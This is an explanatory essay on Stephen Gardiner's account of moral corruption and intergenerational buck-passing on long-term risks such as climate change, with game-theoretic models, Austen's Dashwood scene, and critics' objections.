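# Moral corruption in intergenerational problems: how people excuse inaction on long-term risks

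## Why do long-term collective risks tempt each generation to pass costs on?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner uses "moral corruption" to mean a distortion of moral thinking and talk that makes an unwelcome demand look weaker than it is, or look like a different demand. He developed the idea while writing about climate change. *A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner, 2006) argues that even if people could settle the hard ethical questions about the climate, they might still fail to act, because their situation leaves them so open to self-serving reasoning.

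His account starts from the incentive people have to go ahead with an activity when their generation can take the benefits and leave the costs to later generations. They also have a reason not to look closely at what they are doing.

### The perfect moral storm

Gardiner took his title from Sebastian Junger's book about the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing boat that met three storms at once. A perfect moral storm is likewise a convergence of factors that would each make ethical action difficult on their own. In 2006 he named three. The global storm arises because causes, victims and decision-makers are spread over many countries, and the intergenerational storm because they are spread over time. The theoretical storm arises because existing theory is weak on matters such as scientific uncertainty, justice between generations and the value of nonhuman nature. In *We Never Had Paris*, a critique of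 the 2015 Paris climate agreement, Gardiner (2026) also includes as a factor that the problem crosses species boundaries.

The storm metaphor suggests freak weather, and two of Gardiner's critics, Daniel Shahar and David Schmidtz, objected that it is normal for global diplomacy to fail on a hard problem. Gardiner partly agreed in *Paris in a Stormy Climate*. He had already dropped the word "unusual" from his definition, and he now describes the core of the storm as a set of standing threats that will recur in more or less impure forms. His candidates include nuclear waste, soil erosion and artificial intelligence. He also regards his analysis as necessary but not sufficient to explain climate failure, which leaves room for other causes, such as the power of the fossil-fuel industry.

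### The problem across space

Three features of climate change produce both the global and the intergenerational storm: dispersion of causes and effects, fragmentation of agency, and institutional inadequacy. Gardiner examines each feature first across space and then across time.

The effects of carbon dioxide emissions are dispersed across space. Emissions from any one place affect the climate everywhere, so much of the harm occurs far from the source. Agency is fragmented because the emitters are a vast number of people, firms and states with no common government. Institutions are inadequate because no international body can reliably make a state keep to an emissions limit.

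Analysts usually model this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* opens with a prosecutor who offers the same deal to two robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

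In a prisoner's dilemma over pollution, every party would prefer that all restrict their pollution rather than that nobody does (Gardiner labels this claim PD1). Yet each party, deciding individually, prefers not to restrict its own pollution, whatever the others do (PD2). A tragedy of the commons is essentially the same dilemma over a shared resource.

This problem has a familiar solution. Because countries will keep dealing with one another on trade and security as well as pollution, they can agree to punish whoever breaks the rules. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this kind of arrangement "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". When the penalty for breaking the rules outweighs the gain, each country serves its own interests by complying. A global regime that can enforce such penalties is very hard to build, but on this analysis every country at least has a selfish reason to want one.

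### The problem across time

That selfish reason depends on each country looking after its own citizens indefinitely, including those not yet born. If governments instead favour the people alive now, the three features look much worse.

When a problem's causes and effects are dispersed across time, the harm is delayed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose 2021 figures Gardiner quotes, estimates that 15 to 40 per cent of a pulse of carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for more than a thousand years, and that the sea will keep rising for centuries to millennia. People mostly feel the effects of earlier emissions, and by the time the damage is plain they have committed themselves to much more. Fragmentation is also deeper between generations than between countries, because countries can in principle unite and act as a single agent, while generations that never meet can at best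 act as if they were one. Governments face elections every few years, and markets are geared to the near term. Hourdequin's broadly sympathetic reply, *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's “We Never Had Paris”* (2026), calls the dominant political and economic institutions "presentist".

To isolate what time adds, Gardiner built a model that he calls the Pure Intergenerational Problem. Picture a line of generations that do not overlap. Each can pollute heavily or hold back, and the costs of heavy pollution arrive after its members have died. Two claims describe their position:

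- **PIP1:** almost every generation prefers the outcome in which all restrict pollution to the outcome in which all overpollute.
- **PIP2:** when its turn comes to decide, each generation prefers to overpollute, whatever the others do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation can gain 10 by imposing a loss of 15 on the next. Every generation ends at 0 if none of them does this. If they all do, the first ends at +10, and each later one ends at −5 because it loses 15 and gains 10. The first ten generations together end at −35. Yet no generation has a selfish reason to stop, because imposing the loss leaves it 10 better off whatever its predecessor did. It ends at +10 instead of 0 if its predecessor held back, and at −5 instead of −15 otherwise.

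The word "almost" in PIP1 refers to the first generation, which prefers +10 to 0 and so has no stake in general restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, every party would accept a binding agreement, but here the first generation, which would have to agree first, would refuse. Later generations then refuse too, because a generation that absorbs the 15 and still holds back ends at −15, the worst position in the example, while the whole benefit of its restraint goes to others.

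PIP2 is also harder to overcome than PD2 because the two neighbouring generations cannot meet. If they could, the later one could offer the earlier one 12 to hold back, and both would gain, by 3 and by 2. As it is, the later generation cannot pay or threaten the earlier one, or withhold a favour later, because they will have no future dealings. Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, identified the same obstacle for theories that ground morality in mutually beneficial bargains: the present generation gains nothing by saving, and future people cannot threaten it. Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, thinks it a mistake to call the problem an "intergenerational prisoner's dilemma" because the name suggests remedies that need the parties to be alive at the same time.

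### The tyranny of the contemporary

Gardiner calls the behaviour in the model intergenerational buck-passing, and its repetition by generation after generation the tyranny of the contemporary. *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* describes this pattern in terms of two kinds of good. Front-loaded goods benefit the generation that produces them and leave most of the burdens to later ones; cheap energy from fossil fuel is the standard example. Back-loaded goods, such as early cuts in emissions, impose burdens now and bring benefits later. A generation that cares only about its own time will produce too many front-loaded goods and too few back-loaded ones. The neglect of back-loaded goods is easy to overlook because it can occur without anyone doing anything harmful, when people fail to build what their successors will need.

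The numerical example understates the trouble in one respect, since in it each cost falls on a single generation and stops there. In the version of the model in Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, each group imposes costs on every group that follows. With the same figures, the totals soon diverge:

| Generation | Nobody passes costs on | Everybody does; each cost falls on the next generation only | Everybody does; each cost falls on every later generation |
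|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 2 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | 0 | −5 | −20 |
| 4 | 0 | −5 | −35 |

Gardiner expects the moral position to deteriorate along with the material one. A generation in desperate conditions might be entitled, in self-defence, to emit more greenhouse gas than would otherwise be permissible, and so to harm later people, who may then have to invoke self-defence themselves. On this view, an early generation that acts badly commits two wrongs by harming its successors and by putting some of them in situations where even decent people will harm others.

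### What changes when the assumptions go

No real population is like the one in the model, where generations never overlap and nobody cares what happens after their own time.

When generations overlap, the people who cause a harm bear some of it themselves. If more than two-thirds of the 15 fell within their lifetimes, they would no longer gain by passing it on. The young can also put pressure on the old through votes or through the pensions they agree to fund. Gardiner grants that overlap complicates the problem but denies that overlap removes it. For carbon dioxide he seems to be right, because so much of the harm arrives centuries after anyone now alive could be held to account. The harm is also uneven among people now alive. Thiery and colleagues (2021), whom Gardiner cites, estimated that children under ten in 2020 will live through about four times as many extreme events even if warming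 stops at 1.5°C, while the course of future warming makes relatively little difference for people over 55.

A more ambitious reply holds that the living do depend on the unborn. Corvino (2022), in *Why we need future generations*, points out that much present economic activity makes sense only if people expect there to be later customers and taxpayers. The Channel Tunnel, which cost £9.5 billion in private money, employed some 15,000 workers between 1988 and 1994, and the company behind it did not pay a dividend until 2009. Corvino argues that people not yet born in effect helped to pay those workers. This may well give the living a selfish reason to want successors who are reasonably well off. But that is only a reason to keep them above some threshold, and a generation could do so while still passing on costs that leave them just above it. The unborn also cannot protest by withdrawing their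 side of the exchange.

Relaxing the other assumption, that people have no concern for the next generation, has a larger effect. If people count a loss to the next generation as some fraction of a loss to themselves, then with a gain of 10 and a cost of 15, they will pass the cost on unless that fraction exceeds two-thirds. Even people who give their successors half weight will do it. But the cases that worry Gardiner most have modest benefits and severe costs. Gardiner (2013) gives bigger and more powerful vehicles as an example of the benefits, and flooding and famine as examples of the costs. If the cost is 100 instead of 15, anyone who gives the next generation more than a tenth of the weight they give themselves ought to hold back. Most people would say they care more than that. If they mean it, something must be keeping their societies from acting on that concern.

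### Ruthlessness, shallowness and obliviousness

Gardiner distinguishes three possible drivers, and they call for different remedies.

A ruthless generation literally fits the model's assumption that each generation cares only about its own interests, narrowly understood. Persuading such people to act requires showing them that action benefits them now, for instance because renewable energy has become cheap or because burning fuel damages their own health. This strategy can help, but it fails when the dirtier option is more profitable.

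Shallow people are mistaken about their own interests. They pursue consumption that does them little good, and would be better off with habits that also happened to do less harm to future generations. This diagnosis is hopeful, perhaps too hopeful. It depends on wide agreement about what a good life is, and people often fail to do what they know is good for them, such as exercising more.

Obliviousness, which Gardiner thinks is the most important of the three, is a failure of institutions. People may care about their successors but act through institutions that have no means of registering that concern and turning it into policy, so their society behaves as if nobody cared. Gardiner told the Carnegie Council that he thinks people do care about their successors, though in print he allows that this is an empirical question. The record of climate policy cannot settle it, because ruthless, shallow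 and merely badly organised societies would all produce much the same weak agreements.

The choice between the diagnoses has practical consequences. Hourdequin reports that some of her students, persuaded by Gardiner's pessimism, conclude that ethics has no place in climate policy and that only self-interest will work. She fears that his analysis could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The students have in effect assumed that ruthlessness is the main driver, though Gardiner does not.

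### Shadow solutions

A government can act on a problem and still pass costs on to later generations. It can do this through a shadow solution, a policy that serves present decision-makers' interest in a problem while appearing to address the whole of it. Gardiner explains the idea with three versions of the climate problem that a country's leaders might be trying to solve. Leaders acting as stewards would protect their citizens for centuries to come. Leaders biased towards the current generation would consider only benefits and burdens within the lifetimes of people now alive. Leaders with an elite bias would look after their own interests over the next few elections or business cycles.

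Leaders with either bias may still act on a large scale. They have reason to favor forty-year adaptation plans, military spending and research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, because all of these can help people now alive. They have much less reason to favor deep cuts in emissions, whose main benefits would come after the period they care about. Their conduct becomes corrupt when they present this selective response as a triumph of stewardship.

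The idea bears on a dispute about which game best models climate negotiations between states. Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler proposed the stag hunt, in which each hunter can catch a hare alone, but all prefer a stag, which they can catch only by cooperating. In this model, weak climate agreements are the hare, and states need to trust each other enough to pursue something better. Gardiner replied that governments biased towards the present may already have their stag, because the weak agreement could be what they wanted.

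That would be difficult to prove in any given case. Gardiner expects shadow solutions to grow more active as the danger comes closer, so neither inaction nor modest progress is evidence against his view. A weak treaty might also be the best that sincere negotiators could get. Evidence for his view would come from details such as provisions that serve the interests of people now in power and go no further, together with public claims that greatly overstate what those provisions do.

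### The demand for excuses

People who care somewhat about their successors have a motive to deceive themselves about the harm they pass on. Suppose someone gives the next generation's interests half the weight of their own and stands to gain 10. They can take the gain with a clear conscience only if the next generation loses less than 20. If the evidence points to a loss of 100, they can give up the gain or admit to doing wrong, but it is usually easier to find a reason to believe that the loss is smaller, that somebody else will deal with it, or that the people who will bear it have a weaker claim than they seemed to have. A wholly ruthless generation would not need to deceive itself, though it might still find it useful to deceive others.

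Gardiner remarks that the complexity of climate change is perfectly convenient for a generation that wants to pass the burden on. It can negotiate weak agreements, celebrate them, and take advantage of later generations "without the unpleasantness of admitting it", to others or to itself. Its excuses don't have to be good, because the people with most reason to dispute them are not yet alive, and most of those who hear them share in the gain.

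## What is moral corruption, and how does a person reason into it?

In his 2006 paper "A Perfect Moral Storm", Gardiner described moral corruption only by listing eight strategies that facilitate it, including distraction and hypocrisy. He defined it in his 2011 book of the same name, basing the definition on a passage from Immanuel Kant.

### A definition from Kant

Near the end of the first section of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes how people can undermine their own ordinary grasp of what morality demands. He calls this process a "natural dialectic". According to *Kant on Misology and the Natural Dialectic*, he thought that this process makes moral philosophy necessary.

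Di Paola (2013), in *Climate Change and Moral Corruption*, quotes the definition that Gardiner took from it. In slightly simpler words, moral corruption is:

- (a) a tendency to rationalize, which
- (b) casts doubt on whether moral claims are valid or strict,
- (c) by perverting their status and substance,
- (d) so that they suit people's wishes better, and which
- (e) destroys the qualities that made people respect those claims.

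To rationalize is to look for reasons for a conclusion one already wants, and to examine them less closely than one should. Kant's word for this is *vernünfteln*. Sticker, in *Rationalizing (Vernünfteln)*, explains that the word's ending makes it a diminutive, which suggests a defective use of reason. He illustrates rationalizing with a story about Kant, who allowed himself one pipe of tobacco a day but is said to have used pipes with larger and larger bowls over the years, which let him smoke more without breaking his rule.

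The other parts are easier to see in a moral case. Suppose a man owes a friend £500 and would rather keep it. He can doubt that the debt is valid by persuading himself that the money was a gift, or doubt that it is strict by deciding that a debt between friends can always wait (b). He can change its status, from something he owes to a kindness he might do, or its substance, from £500 to a good dinner (c). All these changes favour him (d), whereas someone who merely reasoned badly about debts would sometimes conclude that he owed too much. By the end, the man's obligation no longer has the feature that makes people respect debts, because it gives way whenever paying is inconvenient (e).

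As Sticker reads Kant, a rationalizer still believes himself fully committed to morality, though he has exchanged it for a more lenient version. Sticker also rejects the assumption, common in psychology, that people rationalize only to justify decisions they have already made. A distorted view of what they owe can also shape their next decision.

### Bribes, ignorance, selfishness and honest mistakes

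In everyday speech, corruption usually means bribery. An official who takes money to approve an unsafe dam may fully understand that he is doing wrong. Di Paola observes that Gardiner mentions several senses of the word at the start of his chapter but then writes almost entirely about corruption of the understanding.

Ignorant people have not encountered the unwelcome demand. A factory owner who burned coal in 1800 did not know that it would warm the planet, and so had nothing to explain away. An openly selfish person understands the demand and refuses it. Gardiner allows for such people in his 2013 reply to his critics, where he takes seriously externalism about moral motivation, the view that someone can see what the right thing to do is and not want to do it.

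Honest error is the hardest to tell from corruption, because an honest person and a corrupt one can reach the same belief in different ways. In a passage that Di Paola quotes, Gardiner explains that if we are tempted by buck-passing, we will be attracted to weak arguments that seem to permit it, and will give them "less scrutiny than we ought". Someone who is honestly wrong would have accepted the same argument even if it had gone against her interests, but outsiders can rarely check this.

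Gardiner is more interested in protecting public debate from bad arguments than in finding people guilty. When the philosopher Christopher Preston defended the sincerity of scientists who study geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), Gardiner replied that he was not writing about their motives. A government may accept a sincere researcher's argument because it is convenient, and the researcher's intentions may then make little difference.

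### How John Dashwood loses £3,000 of generosity

Gardiner's main illustration is a conversation near the start of Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. Henry Dashwood dies only a year after inheriting the Norland estate, which passes to his son John and John's young son, Harry. Henry's widow and her three daughters, John's half-sisters, have £10,000 between them. John is already rich through his mother and his marriage, and the estate will bring him another £4,000 a year.

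At his father's deathbed, John promises to do everything in his power to make the women comfortable. He privately decides to give each sister £1,000, a total of £3,000, which is nine months' income from the new estate. He thinks about the gift with satisfaction for days, but his wife, Fanny, does not approve.

Fanny first argues that half-sisters are no relation and that the old man was probably light-headed when he asked. She also exaggerates the cost, saying John would be robbing Harry and giving away half his fortune. John insists that he gave his word, so "something must be done". But he promised to do everything in his power, and "something" is much less than that. Fanny accepts the word at once and remarks that the something need not be £3,000. The sisters will marry, she says, and the money will never come back. John suggests halving the gift to £1,500.

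Fanny then changes the standard of comparison. She says no brother on earth would do half so much even for real sisters. When John wonders what the women might expect, she tells him the only question is what he can afford. He recalls that each sister will have about £3,000 when their mother dies. Fanny concludes that they need nothing, and John drops the gift in favour of £100 a year to his stepmother for life.

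Fanny objects to the annuity because Mrs Dashwood might live another fifteen years, in which case they would be "completely taken in". She is counting fifteen payments of £100, or £1,500, but this exaggerates the burden because John would still have the £1,500 he had just decided not to give away. At the five per cent interest Fanny assumes elsewhere in the conversation, that sum would pay the annuity for about 28 years. She also presents a duty as a loss of freedom, recalling that her own mother had to pay annuities to three old servants and complained that her income was not her own. John retreats to a present of £50 now and then, and adds his own reason, that the women would only live more expensively if they could count on a regular income.

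Next, Fanny is convinced that John's father never meant money at all, only help with finding a small house and moving their things, and presents of fish and game in season. The four women will have £500 a year, and she cannot imagine how they will spend half of it, since they will have no carriage, no horses and hardly any servants. She is counting as savings the things they will have to give up. The gift John first planned would have raised their income to £650. He now declares that he clearly understands his father's request and will "strictly fulfil" it.

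John still thinks of giving the women some furniture. Fanny points out that they already own the family china, which is finer than her own, and that John owes his father no particular gratitude, since his father would have left them almost everything if he could. She has now recast the victims as the favoured party. John decides that doing more for them than a neighbour would is unnecessary and perhaps even "highly indecorous".

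The headings of Gardiner's chapter, as listed in the Wellcome Collection catalogue, divide the case into an assault on the status of the moral claim, an assault on its content, and indirect attacks. Fanny's assault on its status fails because John will not disown his promise, but she persuades him that the promise meant something else. John takes an active part, proposing the £1,500, the annuity and the occasional £50 himself, while Fanny supplies most of the reasons. Gardiner is much more concerned with John than with Fanny because John has to decide.

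### Why a conscientious person wants moral excuses

On Kant's view, as Sticker presents it, only people who accept morality's authority are tempted to look for excuses. Reason lets people recognise their duties and also gives them an interest in appearing, at least to themselves, to have met them. In Austen's scene, a man who cared nothing for his promise would have kept the £3,000 from the start, without discussing reasons to keep it.

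John says he does not want to do anything mean, so he needs a better reason than the pleasure of having the money. A duty to his son serves, because fathers do have duties to their sons. In a passage that Di Paola quotes, Gardiner writes that specious moral claims let people neglect an unpleasant demand while seeming to take the moral high ground, and may even let them denounce the correct demand as immoral. In *Jane Austen vs Climate Economics*, Gardiner calls this use of values that people ought to respect "part of the genius" of such corruption. Because the values are genuine, an opponent who attacks the argument can seem to be attacking the values.

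Gardiner calls one variety of moral corruption creative myopia. A person defends a course of action with strong moral reasons, but those reasons favour it only because she has already ruled out better alternatives, from motives that the same reasons condemn. John does this when he argues that occasional presents would help the women more than an annuity. If he really cared about their good, he would go back to the £3,000.

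Gardiner suspects that concern for the present poor sometimes serves as an excuse for inaction on climate change. Their needs are real, and most people who stress them are presumably sincere. But poverty today does not by itself justify ignoring future people, and a rich country that cites the poor as its reason for not cutting emissions may not give them the money it saves.

### Does the comparison hold?

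In the book, Gardiner compares John's retreat with that of the rich countries, which committed in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change to preventing dangerous warming and have largely failed to do so. He doesn't offer the resemblance as proof, but reasons that because Austen designed the scene as a case of morally corrupt reasoning, people who recognise their own arguments in it ought to pause. Future generations also resemble Mrs Dashwood and her daughters in having no say in decisions about their future, though John and Fanny could consult the Dashwoods, who are living at Norland, while people who don't exist yet can't be consulted.

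Di Paola objects that John made a promise, whereas individuals have made none to people distant in space or time. Gardiner had called this difference "not too important", because he doubted that duties of justice between generations require that kind of consent. He added that John probably promised because he already felt responsible for his relatives. Di Paola regards this as conjecture, and argues that the promise would bind John whatever he felt and that duties to close family are quite different from duties to humanity at large.

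Gardiner replies that states have in fact made a promise. Nearly all of them ratified the UN convention, which refers to protecting present and future generations, and in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 the leading countries interpreted their commitment as limiting warming to 2°C. This answer is weaker than it looks, because governments made those promises to one another, while Di Paola was writing about individuals. It also doesn't apply to long-term risks that no treaty covers.

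Gardiner puts more weight on a different answer, that the promise adds only a little to a duty John already had. He imagines John telling his father that the money is his to use as he sees fit, whatever the consequences for his sisters. Gardiner thinks it would be just as preposterous for a generation to say this to its successors. The novel gives him some support, since John remarks that his father could hardly have supposed he would neglect the women. Yet when Fanny attacks their claim, John defends it by appealing to his promise, not to kinship or need. Gardiner is probably right that the duty does not depend on a promise, but a promise makes a duty harder to argue away. People who have promised nothing can simply deny that they owe anything, whereas John has to argue his promise down to presents of fish and game.

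Di Paola's deeper objection about clarity is that Gardiner describes corruption as a danger where moral requirements are "otherwise clear", yet counts the weakness of moral theory on these same requirements as one of his three storms. Di Paola cites Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. A large policy change affects who meets whom, and so which children are born. People born under the worse policy would never have existed under the better one, so it is hard to say that the worse policy harmed them. Better theories might solve this problem, or they might show that the supposed duties do not exist, in which case the people who doubted them would have been right.

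Gardiner answers that people can recognise some clear wrongs without having a theory. He quotes John Rawls, who held that one can often see that a proposed answer is mistaken without having a better doctrine ready. Gardiner's main case is a generation that takes modest benefits and imposes very heavy burdens on every later one. People may call this unfair, reckless or callous, and utilitarians, who judge by total welfare, will also condemn it because the burdens clearly outweigh the benefits. He admits that his position is not neutral. Di Paola holds that governments owe most to their living citizens and have a weaker duty to the next couple of generations. Gardiner thinks the onus of proof is on anyone who would let a government impose severe burdens on later people for that reason.

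This reply works for extreme cases. It takes no theory of inheritance to see that John does not keep his promise by giving fish and game. It is much less obvious whether £1,500 would have kept it, and a fair-minded brother might have settled on that sum. Many disputes about long-term risks are similarly unclear, such as how fast to cut emissions or how much to spend now on guarding against a harm that may never come. Sticker thinks a central challenge for Kant is to find a standard for identifying rationalization that does not already assume a particular moral theory. Without one, Kant cannot dismiss rival moral philosophers as rationalizers. Gardiner faces the same difficulty, because he cannot easily distinguish corruption from reasonable disagreement in less extreme cases.

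### Understanding or motivation?

Gardiner traces the perfect moral storm to the motives of individuals, businesses and governments, which act on concerns that do not extend far in space or time. Di Paola asks why Gardiner then puts so much effort into clarifying people's arguments. Understanding a duty better does not necessarily make people want to perform it. And if corruption works by changing people's judgement of what is best, they cannot rely on that judgement to resist it.

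Di Paola draws on a distinction that the philosopher Richard Holton has discussed, between akrasia (acting against one's better judgement) and weakness of will (failing to keep to one's intentions in the face of temptation). The two often occur together, but Di Paola imagines someone who shows akrasia without weakness of will. This person judges that, given climate change, it would be best not to have children, yet intends to have them and bring them up in comfort, and does so with perseverance and perhaps self-sacrifice. Someone who resolves to give up flying, then sees a cheap ticket and decides that one seat makes no difference, shows weakness of will without akrasia, because she breaks her resolution but does what she now thinks best.

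Di Paola uses the distinction to challenge Gardiner. If moral requirements are clear, people who go against them act against their better judgement, and corruption works by clouding their understanding until that judgement shifts. If the requirements are not clear, people have no better judgement for corruption to change, and the fault looks more like weakness of will, a defect of character. Di Paola believes the basic problem is motivational, and that individuals need firm resolutions more than clearer arguments.

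John Dashwood does not fit neatly on either side. By the end of the conversation he no longer thinks he should give £3,000, so he is not acting against his judgement at that point. But he has abandoned an intention under temptation, which is weakness of will in Di Paola's sense, and he did so because bad arguments changed his mind.

Gardiner only partly answers the objection. He agrees that virtue matters, but he distrusts resolutions designed to withstand new information, and he points out that people must know what they should do before they resolve to do it. He says less about why better arguments would motivate anyone.

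The novel suggests a partial answer. John starts out motivated enough to plan the gift unprompted, but Fanny talks him out of it in one conversation, with arguments and a little flattery. Someone who had reminded him then that £3,000 was nine months' rent might have saved the gift. But Austen also describes him as rather cold-hearted and rather selfish, and he felt generous only because he was thinking about his new income. Even if a friend had corrected Fanny's arithmetic, he might well have looked for another excuse.

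## How do distraction, complacency and selective attention keep a risk out of view?

People who pass burdens on to later generations have to keep their excuses going in public for decades, whereas Fanny Dashwood had to persuade only one listener in one conversation. In 2006 Gardiner listed eight strategies that can help them: distraction, complacency, unreasonable doubt, selective attention, delusion, pandering, false witness and hypocrisy. He defined none of them and went on to discuss only selective attention. He thought the list was probably enough because close observers of climate politics would recognise many of the items. Any fuller account of distraction or complacency therefore has to be reconstructed from the ordinary meaning of the words and from how he uses them elsewhere.

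Gardiner's later work does little to fill the gap. Bryan Walker's review of the 2011 book for CleanTechies lists seven strategies, placing selective attention ahead of unreasonable doubt and omitting false witness. Either Gardiner had dropped false witness or Walker left it out. In 2026 Gardiner listed all eight in the original order, with a sentence or so on a few of them and a longer discussion of pandering. He did not explain there how distraction differs from selective attention.

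An example shows how the three differ. Suppose a town council learns that chemical waste under an old factory will probably reach the town's wells in about sixty years, and that removing it now would mean higher taxes for a decade. One councillor replies that the meeting should discuss this winter's flooding instead. That is distraction, because she changes the subject. Another talks at length about the cost and the uncertain date but never mentions the people who will drink the water. That is selective attention, because he stays on the subject but leaves out part of it. A third agrees that the risk is serious, notes that the council already pays for a yearly inspection, and moves to the next item. That is complacency, because she acknowledges the risk but treats the matter as settled.

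### Changing the subject

Distraction works because attention is limited. A council meeting lasts two hours and a parliament can pass only so many laws in a session, so people can keep a risk off the agenda without disputing it. They only have to raise something else that deserves the time, and immediate problems nearly always do. The risk is then left for the next meeting, where the same thing can happen again. Those present have little reason to object, since the delay mostly harms people who are not there.

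A politician can deliberately distract the public from a risk. People also distract themselves, and a group can do so without any plan if most of its members prefer the easier topic. In *Climate Targets and Moral Corruption* (2023), an essay for the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Gardiner expects that people complicit in passing on costs will favour "other, less embarrassing questions".

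A distraction may even concern the same risk it draws attention away from. In 2026 Gardiner warned against spending another decade on "the distraction of trying to revive" the Paris agreement. That label is contestable, because people who want to repair the agreement presumably believe this is the quickest way to bring emissions down, and they are distracted only if they are wrong.

The subject that distracts people from a long-term risk is often more urgent. In a note to the 2006 paper, for example, Gardiner described the United States as distracted by the threat of terrorism. He concluded that this threat and the mistrust between governments at the time did not seem sufficient to explain the inertia on climate policy. Climate change had first become prominent in the 1990s, when international conditions were much better. Rich countries promised then to hold their emissions in 2000 at the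 1990 level, and it soon became clear that this voluntary approach would fail.

If flooding is the real reason the council neglects the waste, the council should start work on it once the flooding is under control. Distraction becomes the better explanation if a new emergency comes up every time, especially if the councillors who raise these emergencies do little about them.

### Simple inattention

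People can also lose sight of a risk without anyone distracting them. In an interview with Conrad, Garland and Shoval (2021), in *CRITIQUE Exchange*, Gardiner recalled the wildfire smoke that had covered Seattle a few years earlier. The authorities told people to stay indoors for a week, and one morning he woke to find the smoke orange. Within a month or two the wind had cleared it, and people were more or less back to normal. The experience strengthened his long-standing doubt that people will act once things get bad.

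In *Vices of inattention*, the philosopher Kathie Jenni (2003) asks why people routinely betray moral commitments that they do, in some sense, hold. Part of her answer is inattention, which ranges from "simple" inattention, an unmotivated lack of focus, to wilful self-deception. She argues that philosophers and psychologists had studied self-deception exhaustively but neglected simple inattention, though it is more common and at least as important in explaining everyday moral failure.

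The councillor who brings up the flooding could be anywhere on Jenni's range. She may be thinking about flooding because it is raining, she may feel uneasy about the waste and prefer not to think about why, or she may have promised the factory's owner to keep the waste off the agenda. The minutes of the meeting would be the same in each case. But moral corruption, as Gardiner defines it, involves bending a demand to suit one's wishes, so a councillor who was only thinking about the rain is not corrupt.

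But Jenni does not excuse her. Jenni argues that inattention hides people's responsibilities to prevent harm, erodes their autonomy and undermines their integrity. She holds that people have a duty to pay attention at least to apparent violations of their own values when they are personally implicated, can affect the outcome, and have had some clue that something is wrong.

For long-term risks, some people meet these conditions much more fully than others. A Seattle driver who lives through a week of wildfire smoke has a clue and is implicated in a small way, but she can do very little about the fires of the next century, except perhaps as a voter. An official who sets energy policy meets all three conditions. A delayed harm also gives few visible clues when prevention is cheapest. Scientific reports surely should count as clues, because otherwise the duty would often begin too late to be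 of much use.

Reminding people of a risk can help show whether they have lost track of it or are avoiding it. Those who have lost track will usually pay attention to it again, at least for a while, whereas those who are avoiding it are more likely to have a reason ready for why now is the wrong time.

### Treating the matter as closed

A complacent person agrees when reminded of a risk, but she looks for some sign that somebody is dealing with it, finds one, and does not ask whether the effort is large enough. The article *Climate dreaming* describes moral corruption in general as "intellectual sloth, serving self-interest". The phrase fits complacency especially well, because complacency requires hardly any argument, only that a person stop asking questions early.

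Gardiner's fullest example is about the standard people use to judge an effort. In his essay on climate targets, a teacher tells a parent that a child is "on track" to graduate and, when asked, explains that this means a 50 to 66 per cent chance. That figure is for an average child, and the school does not know whether this child is at higher risk. Most parents would be outraged by such a forecast, which also leaves out the downward spirals that some pupils fall into and includes the benefits of new teaching technologies that nobody has tested.

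Gardiner finds a counterpart to each of these admissions in mainstream projections for the Paris targets of 1.5°C and 2°C:

- **The odds.** Analysts count the world as on track if it has a 50 to 66 per cent chance of staying below the limit. Gardiner suggests 95 per cent or more, given what is at stake.
- **The sensitivity of the climate.** Modellers typically use a middle estimate of how much warming extra emissions cause. On a high estimate, some models imply that the world had used up its carbon budget for 1.5°C by 2021, and others project about 4.5 to 7°C by 2100 if emissions are also high.
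- **The shape of the change.** Modellers normally assume that warming proceeds smoothly, though scientists expect tipping points and feedbacks such as the thawing of permafrost.
- **Future technology.** Every mainstream scenario for 1.5°C and most of those for 2°C rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a massive scale, typically beginning as early as 2030. Much of the technology is untested or does not exist.

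These assumptions compound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan has a 66 per cent chance of success if carbon removal works and a 10 per cent chance if it does not. If removal has a 50 per cent chance of working, the plan's overall chance of success is 38 per cent, but officials who assume removal will work can still describe the plan as on track.

This can happen without anyone lying. Modellers choose a definition, officials repeat the label, and the public hears two reassuring words without the conditions attached. Gardiner adds that activists then look like neurotic parents who ought to trust the school. He acknowledges that nobody says the world is on track for the Paris targets, but he objects that even meeting this standard would mean taking a large gamble with other people's lives.

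People may have innocent reasons for choosing such a standard. A modeller may use the middle estimate because it is the best single forecast, or accept even odds because every stricter target already looks out of reach. But the best forecast is not always the right basis for a safety decision. Engineers design a bridge for the heaviest load it is likely to carry rather than the average load, and this isn't considered pessimistic. One sign of complacency is that people accept odds for others that they would reject for their own children, and readers can use Gardiner's story to check themselves for this. Another is that people loosen the standard whenever they fall short of it. People who are confident but not complacent can say beforehand what result would show that their efforts were too small, and they keep looking for that result.

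Complacency can also come from comparing action with doing nothing instead of with what is needed. When Conrad and colleagues asked Gardiner about COP26, the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, he objected to the idea that people cannot be corrupt because they are "doing something". According to major analyses, global emissions needed to fall by six or seven per cent every year for the rest of the decade. At seven per cent a year, emissions halve in just under ten years. Gardiner thought that a very small fall was more likely and that a rise would not be very surprising. A very small fall would be better than nothing, but it would not meet the target.

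Comparisons with the past can be just as reassuring. In the 2026 paper, Gardiner quotes a deliberately simple model from his 2011 book, in which successive generations of rich and powerful people make climate policy in twenty-year periods. They do very little from 1990 to 2009 and a modest amount from 2010 to 2029. From 2030 to 2049 they do more to cut emissions, but focus mainly on adaptation, military spending and geoengineering research. In every period the leaders can truthfully say they are doing better than their predecessors, even though they may never do enough.

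### Leaving things out

Selective attention is easy when a problem is hard in several ways, because people can discuss some real difficulties at length while ignoring others. According to Gardiner, many political actors stress scientific uncertainty, simple economic calculations with high discount rates, and the threat that action poses to people's way of life. They say much less about the scientific consensus or the conflict between generations, which seem to impose a clearer and more immediate burden.

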